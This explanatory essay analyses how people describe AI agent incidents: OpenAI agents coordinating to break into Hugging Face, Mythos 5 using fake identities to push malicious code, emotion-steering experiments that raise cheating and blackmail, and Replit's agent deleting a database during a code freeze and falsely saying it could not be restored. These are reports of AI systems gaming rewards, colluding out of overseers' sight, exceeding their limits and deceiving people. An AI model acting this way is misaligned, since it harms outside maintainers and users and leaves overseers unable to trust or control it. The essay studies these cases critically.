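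The evidence for "sacrifice" is stronger. Some experiments on the board required an agent to do something that would probably make it fail its own task, such as taking down the program it was supposed to attack, so that the others could see what happened. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little of their budget left, and sometimes pressed them hard. The word appears in the traces themselves, one of which includes "Sacrifice rational." But a person who makes a sacrifice gives up something they value, and the same trace describes the value of the agent's remaining chances as "maybe already near zero". Another trace quoted by Patel fits the word somewhat better. In it, the agent expresses reluctance to throw away its remaining budget, then agrees for the sake of the group, although it also describes its own prospects as reduced. METR's term "self-risking" is less vivid but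 fits both cases.

The word "died" gives an investigator no useful information beyond the fact that a run ended. METR could not establish why it ended. The model still existed, and OpenAI could start another copy until 25 July, when it stopped all use of the model.

### Mental verbs in the official reports

Both official reports use mental verbs freely. OpenAI writes that the agent of 12 May "reasoned" that another agent might have the missing file and "realized" that it could leave a message. It also writes that agents "looked to cheat" and that the models were explicit in their traces about "deception attempts". METR writes that agents "believed" that the scorer would check their work, "hoped" to learn more about it, and were "willing" to risk failure. An objection to mental verbs and moral words as such therefore applies to all three accounts. Patel's essay differs from the two reports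 in stating emotions as facts and using the vocabulary of life, death and society.

Some of these verbs help explain the agents' behavior. The agents had the right answer but did not simply submit it, and this makes sense if they "believed" in a check that didn't exist. An engineer could test this explanation by rerunning the task with a truthful note that the scorer checks only the flag, and seeing whether the agents then submit it at once.

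Mental verbs can also wrongly make agents look innocent. A month before the reports came out, Fortune (2026) ran the subheading "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". METR later found that agents had recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, and had joined in anyway. One trace read, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The evidence behind the early wording could not support a claim about what the agents knew.

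METR's wording deserves some caution, because some of the human-like language in its report may come from the AI assistants its investigators used. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so they gave much of the reading to assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They warn that these assistants would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was.

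OpenAI also allowed METR to print only thirty snippets of the traces word for word. The rest are paraphrases, which METR sets in curly brackets. Patel cites a paraphrase that begins with the label "{[Excitement]" as evidence that an agent was "delighted", without telling readers that the curly brackets mark a paraphrase.

### What each account leaves out

People at OpenAI saw signs of trouble well before the break-in. Around 26 May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as "an improvised message board". The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI, which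 disclosed these events, says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the significance of the board at the time. It concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

A hurried reader of OpenAI's report could easily miss these warnings, though. The table of key events at the end lists what agents did on 26 and 29 June but omits the May observation and what staff decided on 27 June. This omission doesn't involve human-like wording. The report also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which fits poorly with its own findings about training. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs, it found that cheating had increased as training went on, and that agents had earned rewards for breaking out of the set-up they were given. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave both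 the warnings and the training more prominence than OpenAI had.

The report is strongest on the conditions that produced the behaviour. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to end up there. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI also found that restoring ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Neither the essay nor most of the commentary on it mentions that result, though it bears directly on how fixed the agents' supposed motives were.

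METR's report is the best source on what the agents wrote to one another, but it has little about the people in charge because its scope was limited. OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed to exclude how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI responded. METR lists these limits openly, but an agreement about scope can keep human decisions out of a report more thoroughly than any choice of verb.

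Patel's essay puts the events in chronological order, which neither report does for a general reader. It also gives proper weight to the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to a research cluster inside OpenAI, and Patel points out that no independent investigator has examined that episode. Patel criticises OpenAI in places, for "sloppy" training and a "lazy grader". But the essay omits the observation in May, the alert of 27 June and the fact that OpenAI had turned safeguards off. Patel writes in the opening paragraph that humans were "more or less in the dark about the scope of the conspiracy". That may be true of OpenAI's leaders, but the responders of 27 June knew about the message board and let the run continue.

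### Objections about truth

Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex who studies consciousness, posted the best-known reply to the essay, and Marcus, a longtime critic of AI hype, reprinted the core of it. Seth rejects Patel's phrases one at a time. He says the agents did not feel a week pass while they banged their heads against a wall, because they "do not experience anything", and did not die, because they were never alive. He adds that they do not "assume things, think things, want things, or figure things out".

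This treats two groups of words as one, though they need different evidence. For the words about feeling and dying, Patel offers only the agents' own text, and Parmy Olson, a technology columnist for Bloomberg, is right to find that insufficient. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, Olson discusses a trace containing the words "emotional check" and "gut says" and says there is no evidence the agent experienced emotion or grasped the concept of mortality. Readers can accept her point without sharing Seth's certainty that the agents felt nothing. A writer who reports giddiness as a fact should give readers some reason to believe it.

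Seth's ban on "assume" and "think" is harder to defend, because it would rule out METR's statement that agents believed there was a check on their transcripts, which is among the most informative sentences in either report. Seth's objection would be stronger if it treated "assumed" separately from "died".

Patel answered the critics in an addendum, which quotes a complaint that these "are not civilizations nor do they have desires". *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) traces the complaint to Sriram Krishnan, another critic on the social network X. Patel replies that he would not hesitate to call an alien species that behaved this way a civilization, and that he sees no value in refusing "the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" when behaviour is "impossible to make sense of without these concepts". This is a serious defence of "assumed" and "wanted",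 but it does not justify "giddy", "delighted" or "died", which are not words of intention, motivation or collaboration. Patel also assumes what is in dispute when he compares the agents to an alien species, since people would take such a species to be alive.

Seth also worries that such language will fuel calls for AI rights and welfare. This is a prediction about readers, but whether it is a good objection to the language depends on whether the language is true. If agents could suffer, calls for their welfare would be reasonable. The addendum doesn't address this worry.

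### Objections about explanation

Seth's second reason is that people who credit agents with properties they lack may misunderstand why the agents acted as they did. Olson makes the same point by citing OpenAI's "less cinematic" explanation: reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorized communication. Olson writes that none of these requires agents to feel loyalty or fear death.

That is correct, and it is a reason to drop Patel's more dramatic words but not the rest, because OpenAI's explanation and Patel's answer different questions. Reward in training explains why the models tended to cheat and to use improvised channels, but it doesn't by itself explain why agents that already had the right answer attacked Hugging Face in particular. All three accounts explain that by what the agents took to be true. OpenAI writes that they "inferred" that Hugging Face might host solutions to their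 tasks, while METR and Patel write that they expected to find clues there about how the scorer worked. Seth's alternative, that agents do what their code tells them "just as water finds its way down a slope", would not have helped anyone predict the attack. Nobody at OpenAI wrote code telling agents to attack Hugging Face, and their written instructions confined them to one weakness in one program.

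The addendum mostly succeeds on this point, and others have developed it further. Goedecke (2026), in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, argues that we can predict agents' group behaviour better by treating them as human-like than by treating them as ordinary programs. The essay now says that the behaviour is "impossible" to make sense of without mental concepts, as does the version quoted in Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate*. Olson quotes Patel as saying "difficult", which would have been easier to defend.

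Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and writer on technology, objects in *Models Don't Go Rogue* (2026) that "1,200 agents" means "one model, run 1,200 times". (Strictly it was two models, but one supplied nearly all the copies.) The addendum doesn't answer this objection, which matters for whether "civilization" is the right word. Patel is struck that not one agent tried to alert a human, and writes, "Even the Mafia would be jealous of this level of omertà." But the silence is less remarkable than it would be among a thousand people, any of whom might have talked, because copies of one model with the same training and similar tasks are much closer to making a single decision over and over. Their readiness to cooperate is less surprising for the same reason.

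The copies did not all behave the same way. METR records conflicts between agents, and a few per cent of the 533 that had been on the board for some hours when the attack began did not quickly join in. Salvaggio allows for such variation. Still, an explanation of why the agents acted together should start with what they had in common, and calling them a "civilization" draws attention to their supposed society instead.

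### Objections about responsibility

The first of Seth's three reasons is that human-like language distracts from the "lax sandboxing and evaluation protocols" that let the break-in happen. Olson likewise writes, "The danger is real, but the failures were human." The economist Christian Catalini, quoted by Gizmodo, wants readers to "follow the money", because companies in a race have every incentive to treat security as something that slows them down.

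Patel replies that anyone who thinks smarter models might one day manipulate the training of their successors should be alarmed "regardless of what vocabulary you want to use". Olson had already granted the danger, and the reply doesn't address who was at fault. It also weakens the case for the essay's wording, since if the alarm is justified in any vocabulary, Patel could have raised it without writing about deaths and brave comrades.

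The objection is strongest on the warning signs that Patel left out. Patel got the priorities wrong by telling readers that two of the coordinating agents were Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great but not telling them about the decision of 27 June. It is less clear that the metaphors caused the omission, since Patel could have kept them all and added a sentence about the on-call staff. None of the critics showed that readers of the essay blamed OpenAI any less.

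Salvaggio objects to the word "rogue" because of three decisions attributed to OpenAI, which are that it turned off the safety mechanisms, set tasks with no solution and "left a door open" to the internet through the software server. Salvaggio's alternative is "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" This is a better description than Fortune's headline, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), because it draws attention to choices that people made. But all three claims are somewhat overstated. OpenAI disabled only some safeguards, the test's designers had not meant to include impossible tasks, and agents twice forced their way through the server using flaws nobody had known about. After the first time, though, OpenAI had reason to expect a second. The addendum defends using words for what agents intend but does not mention what OpenAI had switched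 off.

The critics also make mistakes. Olson writes that the attacks on Hugging Face ran from May to late July, but OpenAI dates the intrusion to 11–13 July and treats the agents' use of exposed Hugging Face accounts in May as a separate matter. Olson also writes that the company spotted warning signs "months earlier", but staff first saw them about six weeks before the break-in. Olson admits needing to do better with the language of AI, and the article's opening sentence, which claims that the agents "deceived their human overseers", is a fair example. The findings of both investigations suggest otherwise. METR found that whenever agents reasoned about faking their transcripts, the target was the automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human reviewers.

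Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that attributing autonomy or intent to the company's models is "a convenient framing" for OpenAI, because it lets the company escape responsibility and makes its products look powerful. OpenAI's technical report gives this some support. It describes the incident as the first known case of an "automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization", and agents are the subject of most of its sentences about the intrusion. But the report also includes the disabled safeguards, the unsolvable tasks and the advice of 27 June, and the critics who blame OpenAI took much of their evidence from it.

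## Is it ever right to say that an agent wanted, knew or lied?

Khlaaf's complaint is about who gains when people say that an agent intended something. Such a description can suit a company's interests and still be true. Philosophers debated whether chess programs and thermostats could have intentions long before AI agents were breaking into servers. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of intentional language, meaning words such as "believed", "wanted" and "tried".

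### Three ways to predict a machine

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. They could in principle predict a chess computer's moves by tracing every current through its circuits, but working out even one move would take longer than the game. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the thing does what its makers built it to do. This is how people know, without opening the case, that an alarm clock will ring at seven.

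Someone who takes the intentional stance predicts what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given the information it has had, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever would serve those wants if those beliefs were true. A chess player who leaves a queen undefended and expects the computer to take it has reasoned this way, probably without noticing.

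Predicting a system's behaviour from the design stance takes less work than predicting it from physics, but it assumes that the system works as designed, so it fails on a broken clock. The intentional stance takes less work still, but it assumes that the system is rational in the relevant respect. When it isn't, Dennett advises returning to the design stance and looking for the fault.

Intentional language can also add nothing to a prediction. Dennett imagines a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is and "believes" it is already in the best place. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but anyone could predict that without mentioning its wants. The intentional stance is worth taking only where it yields predictions that would be much harder to make another way.

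### Goedecke's argument

The software engineer Sean Goedecke applied this reasoning to AI agents in September 2026, during the quarrel over Patel's essay, and cites Dennett in a footnote. The argument has three premises:

1. Treating agents as human-like predicts what they do.
2. Treating them as programs conditioned by their training data predicts it less well.
3. A description that predicts better is a reasonable one to use, even for someone who makes no claim about the system's inner life.

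The support for the claim about prediction is mostly hindsight. Goedecke writes that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in cooperated, gave up their own chances for the group, divided into planners and executors, and sometimes argued or refused. Thinking of agents as human-like can explain all of that, but it could also explain the opposite behaviour. If the agents had quarrelled for five days and one of them had alerted OpenAI, that would also have looked human, because people betray their groups and report their colleagues. Goedecke offers a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, as "arguably" an earlier forecast, but that essay is about how a society of rational people might win a war.

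Narrower claims are more useful because they can be shown to be false. *Role play with large language models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, gives a good example. Suppose a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object. A human player who says this has normally picked one. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its earlier answers, such as a hat. But if the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. The natural human-like description, that it was thinking of a hat, would therefore be wrong.

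Whether human-like language explains a program better than a mechanistic description depends on which mechanistic description is used. Goedecke writes that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move by that chess program better than "Stockfish is multiplying floating-point numbers". It does, but the second description is close to the physical stance, and nobody would use it to repair a chess program. A design-stance description would be that the program searches possible continuations to a certain depth and scores the positions it reaches. Unlike talk of protecting the king, this predicts that the program may misjudge a danger just beyond its search depth.

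An agent, too, can be described by its goals or by its design, and an investigator who gives up either description loses something. An agent's goal is a good guide to its next command, which no engineer can yet work out from billions of weights. But OpenAI learned from the design which runs were most likely to go wrong, because nearly all the discussion on the message board came from tasks that no model had ever solved.

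People have long disputed whether the usefulness of such language justifies taking it literally. Goedecke takes the modest view that "the agent wanted the file" means that the agent behaved as a person who wanted the file would. People say that Amazon "wants" something or "is afraid of" a rival without supposing that the company has feelings, and they say that Hamlet wants justice although Hamlet is only words on a page. Freire and colleagues also accept "as-if" descriptions of goals and memory, and treat real intentionality or understanding as a separate question that requires its own evidence for each capacity.

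Dennett's view is stronger than the one in Goedecke's footnote. Dennett holds that no further fact separates real beliefs from as-if beliefs. On his view, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs, in the only sense there is. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known counterexample, a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a given length and looks each one up. It would pass as a thinker, yet most people feel that it doesn't think. The table would be too big to fit in the universe, and language models don't work by looking up stored conversations, but the example still makes it plausible that how a system produces its behaviour matters as well as what the behaviour is.

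An investigator who writes that an agent was "trying to reach the internet" doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the sentence is useful if the prediction it implies is correct. This defence is harder to make for "lied" and "panicked", because few people who use those words are only making a prediction.

### The case against

Drew McDermott's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976) is the source of the complaint about naming a program loop "UNDERSTAND" before showing that the program understands anything. He also thought the name of the General Problem Solver, a famous early program, had caused needless excitement about a rather limited puzzle solver, and he proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

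A defender of intentional language can fairly reply that failure reports are different, because their writers describe behaviour that has already happened and can point to a log. But the warning still applies to people who design tests. Researchers who build a "deception test" and record every failure as deception chose the word before they saw any behaviour.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025), a paper largely from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a related criticism of research on "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. Summerfield and colleagues compare this research with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Researchers in that field were fond of their animals and relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" at the sight of a swan. When the psychologist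 Herbert Terrace reviewed video of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs copied what the teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in work on scheming, where they think researchers are too ready to see human traits, depend on anecdotes and have no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They object to the weak evidence and don't claim that AI systems can't scheme, so better experiments could answer their objection.

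Experiments on behaviour would not satisfy critics who think that verbs like "want" and "know" imply experience. On this view, wanting something means feeling drawn to it and knowing something means being aware of it, so such verbs are false of a system that has no experiences. Seth's refusal to say that agents "want" or "think" things seems to rest on this idea.

The objection that agents have no conscious experience is weak against "believed" and "knew", because a person in dreamless sleep still knows the way home. People also distinguish between a thing's ability to plan and act and its ability to feel, and Freire and colleagues point out that granting a system the first doesn't commit anybody to granting it the second. The objection is much stronger against "panicked" and "suffered", which mostly describe feelings.

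Shanahan and colleagues offer a compromise, which is to treat a chatbot as playing a character. It can be reasonable to describe the character in ordinary psychological terms, they argue, while remembering that the system producing it is very different. "The agent was afraid of being shut down" then means roughly that the model was playing the part of someone who fears being shut down. They don't find this reassuring, because a system with access to email can do as much damage playing a threatened character as a threatened person could. Goedecke's comparison with Hamlet fails here, since Hamlet's sword never hurts anyone in the audience.

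Archer (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, written with Nobel Suhendra, develops a similar view by describing language models as "plot extenders", which continue whatever course of events their input has started. Archer holds that language models, unlike people, can't notice that a plan has become absurd, step back from it and either drop it or make it their own. On this view, a model never has a plan of its own to rebel with, so "rogue" is the wrong word. The evidence doesn't support such a strong claim about what models could never do, but the prediction that agents will tend to carry on with whatever they have started can be tested.

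The primatologist Frans de Waal warned against the opposite mistake in *Are We in Anthropodenial?* (1997). He called it "anthropodenial", the refusal to see human-like traits in other animals that have them. He argued that because chimpanzees and humans are close relatives, similar behaviour in similar circumstances probably has similar causes. This argument doesn't apply to language models, which share no ancestors with people and learned from human writing, so they could produce human-sounding text by quite different means. But refusing to use a human term is still a judgement that can be wrong. When OpenAI blocked the routes its agents had used to reach the internet, the agents were back online within about a day. Anyone who had described them as seeking a connection would have expected them to look for another way out.

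### Replaying the British incident

The UK AI Security Institute has since tested a claim about an agent's intentions in a real failure. In late July 2026, it was measuring how well several models could attack simulated computer networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute ran seven models 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

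In the worst run, the instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended solution. Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods and failed. It then submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the test and used fake identities to press for the code's approval. The maintainer caught and rejected it, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

During the run, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". That suggests an innocent explanation, that it thought they were part of the exercise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that the institute was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action".

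*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) investigated this by replaying the run. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, because the full record no longer fits in its input. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced loaded words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added between 0 and 16 pieces of information implying or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The agent continued from each version for up to 50 turns, while a simulator invented the results of its commands so that nothing reached the outside world. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of added information. In separate branches, they stopped the run and asked the model direct questions, such as whether continuing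 would harm a real person.

Anthropic replayed the same run independently. The table combines the institute's results with Anthropic's, which come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

| Replayed by | Starting point | Change to the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | just before the malicious submission | 16 pieces of information that the target is real | attack continued in 25 of 25 |
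| UK AISI | the same | the same 16, plus a section saying not to attack | attack continued in 3 of 25 |
| Anthropic | early in the run | none | attack began in 83% |
| Anthropic | early in the run | the model's own reasoning now notes possible harm to real people | attack began in 13% |
| Anthropic | middle or late in the attack | none | model stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic | middle or late in the attack | record now shows that the developers are real | model stopped by itself in 5% |

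If Mythos 5 kept attacking because it believed the maintainer was fictional, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. With about four added pieces of information, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm real people. Yet even with all sixteen, it attacked in all 25 replays, a result compatible with a true stopping rate of up to about 11 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. A direct prohibition made far more difference than any amount of information about the victim.

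"It thought the target was fake" is therefore a poor explanation of why the attack went on. The replays don't quite establish that Mythos 5 knew the target was real and attacked anyway, either, because the branch that answered correctly had been asked a question, while the branch that attacked was partway through a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult work. When we say that someone believes something, we normally assume that what they would say if asked is roughly what they act on. This model's answers and actions didn't match, so neither "believed" nor "knew" refers to a single state, and the clearest report says both what the model answered when asked and what it did during the task.

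The model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was fictional were also odd. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged plainly invalid and counted how many of the model's answers used each one. In 90 per cent of answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the project showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, as many human programmers do. In 17 per cent, it argued that a proper exercise would never send it against an outsider, so the outsider must be part of the exercise. In 12 per cent, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was artificial, although it really was 2026.

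All of these errors favoured the conclusion that would let the attack proceed. Mythos 5 also made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call the pattern "motivated reasoning", in quotation marks, and think the motive is probably completing the assigned task. They also hypothesise, without having had access to the training process, that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions allowed them to finish. The two explanations are compatible, since such training would produce a system whose errors look motivated. Dennett's advice to switch to the design stance when rationality fails is sound here.

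This is much closer to what Summerfield and colleagues asked for than a screenshot of an alarming sentence. The researchers replayed a baseline and a varied condition and counted outcomes across several models. Six of the seven models compared often continued attacking in conditions where they answered, when asked, that the attack would harm real people. But this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real. The researchers also relied on a language model to simulate the environment and classify the results.

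These experiments support Archer's prediction about carrying on. A note about harm early in the record usually prevented the attack, but a correction halfway through hardly ever ended it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's hypothesis is a kind of "momentum". The experiments count against the stronger claim that models can't step back from a plan, because a prohibition stopped 22 of the 25 replays. In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent. When Mythos 5.1 held back, the main reason in its reasoning trace was that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds, whereas Mythos 5 mostly held back because of practical obstacles.

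Ahmed (2026), in *'Going rogue'*, quotes Seth making the opposite claim, that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That description may fit the incident Seth had in mind, but it can't fit the three replays in which the model attacked despite an instruction in the record not to.

In its early replays, Anthropic changed the model's reasoning as well as its evidence. The fall from 83 to 13 per cent shows that Mythos 5 seldom starts an attack once its written reasoning mentions harm to real people, but it doesn't show that the model would have raised the matter by itself. In the institute's replays, the share of attacking runs with any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11 to 57 per cent, depending on the model.

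*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) is a fair headline for the replays, in which the input contained plain statements about the harm and they made no difference to the attack. It is less well supported for the July attack itself, because the original record contained no such statements and the model's own summaries had described real people as simulated.

### Whether the agent was dishonest

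Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the nine runs, out of 43, in which Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations. Anthropic called its own model's conduct in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty", which is some evidence against the suspicion that firms choose human-like words only to flatter their models.

The phrase has better support than "lied" had in the case of the deleted customer table, where the agent stated that a backup existed without having checked. Mythos 5 wrote to the maintainers as if it were a human user, then had a second invented person vouch for the code. XenoSpectrum adds that when a reviewer found problems, Mythos 5 attributed them to an honest mistake and pretended to fix them while trying to insert the malicious code again. The model's own record showed that it had created the second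 account and was still trying to get the code accepted. The false statements also had an evident use, since approval depended on the maintainers believing them.

A poker player who bluffs deceives the others without being dishonest, because everyone has agreed to the game. If Mythos 5 had been treating the maintainers as simulated people in an exercise, it would still have deceived them, but the blame implied by "dishonesty" would be harder to justify. The replays weaken that excuse but don't rule it out. They show that the model was disposed to keep attacking when its record indicated that the people were real, but they can't show what it would have answered at each moment in July.

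"Dishonest" can also describe a settled trait, which has to hold across situations. Both organisations found far fewer attacks from newer Anthropic models, but they explain the drop differently. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped. Järviniemi and colleagues observe that the newer models more often mention in their reasoning that they may be undergoing a test of their alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits (UK AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026). Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2 per cent of runs. The evidence therefore supports neither a headline saying that Anthropic's models have become honest nor one calling them liars by nature.

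### Emotion concepts inside a model

Replays can test claims about an agent's goals and information. They are less useful for testing a claim that it "panicked", because a model trained on human writing can produce the words of a frightened person without being in any unusual state. Researchers with access to the model's internal activity can check for such a state directly.

Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They took 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt each one. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the model's internal activity, which at any point in a text is a long list of numbers. In simplified form, the pattern for an emotion *e* is

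v(*e*) = average activity in stories about *e* − average activity in the stories about all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. Comparing the model's current activity *h* with v(*e*) measures how strongly the concept is present. Researchers can also push the model towards the emotion, which they call steering, by replacing *h* with *h* + α·v(*e*), where α sets the strength.

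The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional vocabulary. In a prompt where a user mentioned having taken a painkiller, raising the dose towards a lethal level strengthened the "afraid" pattern and weakened the "calm" one. In programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger as attempts failed and peaked when the model considered cheating. To test whether the patterns helped cause the cheating, the researchers steered the model directly. It cheated more when steered towards "desperate" and less when steered towards "calm".

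In another experiment, the model played an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs without steering. Steering towards "desperate" again raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. Moderate steering towards anger also increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model tended to reveal the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage.

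These results support using some emotion words to describe how a model functions. A pattern inside the model corresponds to desperation, responds to the circumstances that make people desperate, and changes behaviour in a similar direction. The results also suggest that a model's text is an unreliable guide to whether that pattern is active. Some runs steered towards desperation cheated more while their written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Conversely, an agent that writes "I panicked" may have had no such pattern active when it acted.

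Whether the model felt anything remains open, and Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly that their findings don't imply experience. An internal pattern for fear that shapes behaviour could be expected if the model were afraid, but also if it had merely learned to write as frightened people do, since predicting their words requires some representation of their state. The patterns are also mostly local, so when the model writes a story they follow the character's emotions, and then they may go back to reflecting the assistant's situation. This fits the role-play account of Shanahan and colleagues. It could also mislead investigators, because a high reading for "afraid" could come from a frightened user.

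### A verdict for each kind of word

Plain agentive wording, such as "Mythos 5 submitted the code", needs no more than a log.

Saying that an agent "aimed at" a result requires evidence that it would have tried another route if the first had failed, and would have stopped once it had the result. The evidence is good for Mythos 5, which had to retrieve hidden data. It changed methods repeatedly, and it gave up on attacks mainly because of practical obstacles. A single logged command, such as the deletion of the customer table, isn't enough. "Wanted" is an acceptable synonym in conversation, but "aimed at" is better in a written report because it covers everything the evidence supports without hinting at a feeling.

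"Knew" requires that the information was available to the agent, that the agent could use it to answer a question, and that changing it would have changed what the agent did. The replayed Mythos 5 met the first two conditions but not the third. "Its record stated that the maintainer was real, and it attacked anyway" is longer than "it knew" but much more informative. "Thought" and "believed" need the same kind of test, and are suspect when they excuse the agent.

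It is fair to say that an agent lied if it made a false statement, its own record contained the correct information, and there is reason to think it made the statement for its effect on the reader. The best evidence for the last condition is a comparison in which the agent tells the truth when nothing depends on the lie. Even without that comparison, Mythos 5 came close enough to meeting these conditions when it invented supporters that "deceived the maintainers" is a fair description. "Went rogue" is less justified, because the institute had left the internet connection open, the instructions were faulty, and the most likely motive was finishing the job that people had assigned. It is more accurate to write that Mythos 5 went beyond its limits.

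Saying that an agent "panicked" can be a claim about how it functioned or about what it felt. To support the claim about function, investigators need to measure an internal state, or at least show a change in behaviour that follows a threat and disappears when they remove the threat. A journalist will almost never have the measurement, because it requires access to the model's internal activity. There is no accepted test for whether an agent felt panic.

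## When the agent says it panicked: what a machine's own account is worth

In the best-known case of an AI agent said to have panicked, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025, and its answers to the user's questions included the word "panicked". A reporter who writes "The agent's reply included the word 'panicked'" is giving a quotation that anyone with the screenshot can check, but "The agent panicked" is a claim about what happened. Much of the coverage used the word "admitted". "The agent admitted that it panicked" looks like a quotation but makes the same claim, because "admitted" implies that the statement is true.

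### The Replit database

Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, had been building an app with Replit's agent for more than a week. On 17 July, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he complained that the agent kept hiding bugs behind fake data and reports. The next day he reported that it had deleted his production database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

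Lemkin then questioned the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes him asking, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The question assumed the agent was at fault, and the agent agreed at length. In other replies, it called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". When asked to score its behaviour on a scale of catastrophe, it answered 95 out of 100.

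The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. According to his posts, which LatestLY reprinted, the agent said it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that included database changes.

| What the agent's output stated | What could check it | What is known |
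|---|---|---|
| It destroyed the production data | the command log and the database | Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion |
| It had orders to change nothing | the text of its instructions | Lemkin says he had declared a freeze |
| It panicked when queries came back empty | a rerun with different query results | no evidence beyond the output |
| Nobody could restore the data | the documentation, or an attempt | false |

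Lemkin and several headlines called the last of these a lie, which goes beyond the evidence. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". A company spokesperson told IT Brew (*How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, 2026) that the agent had "hallucinated", and that Replit now makes it search the documentation first. Replit would prefer an innocent explanation, but if this one is right, the agent simply stated something it hadn't checked.

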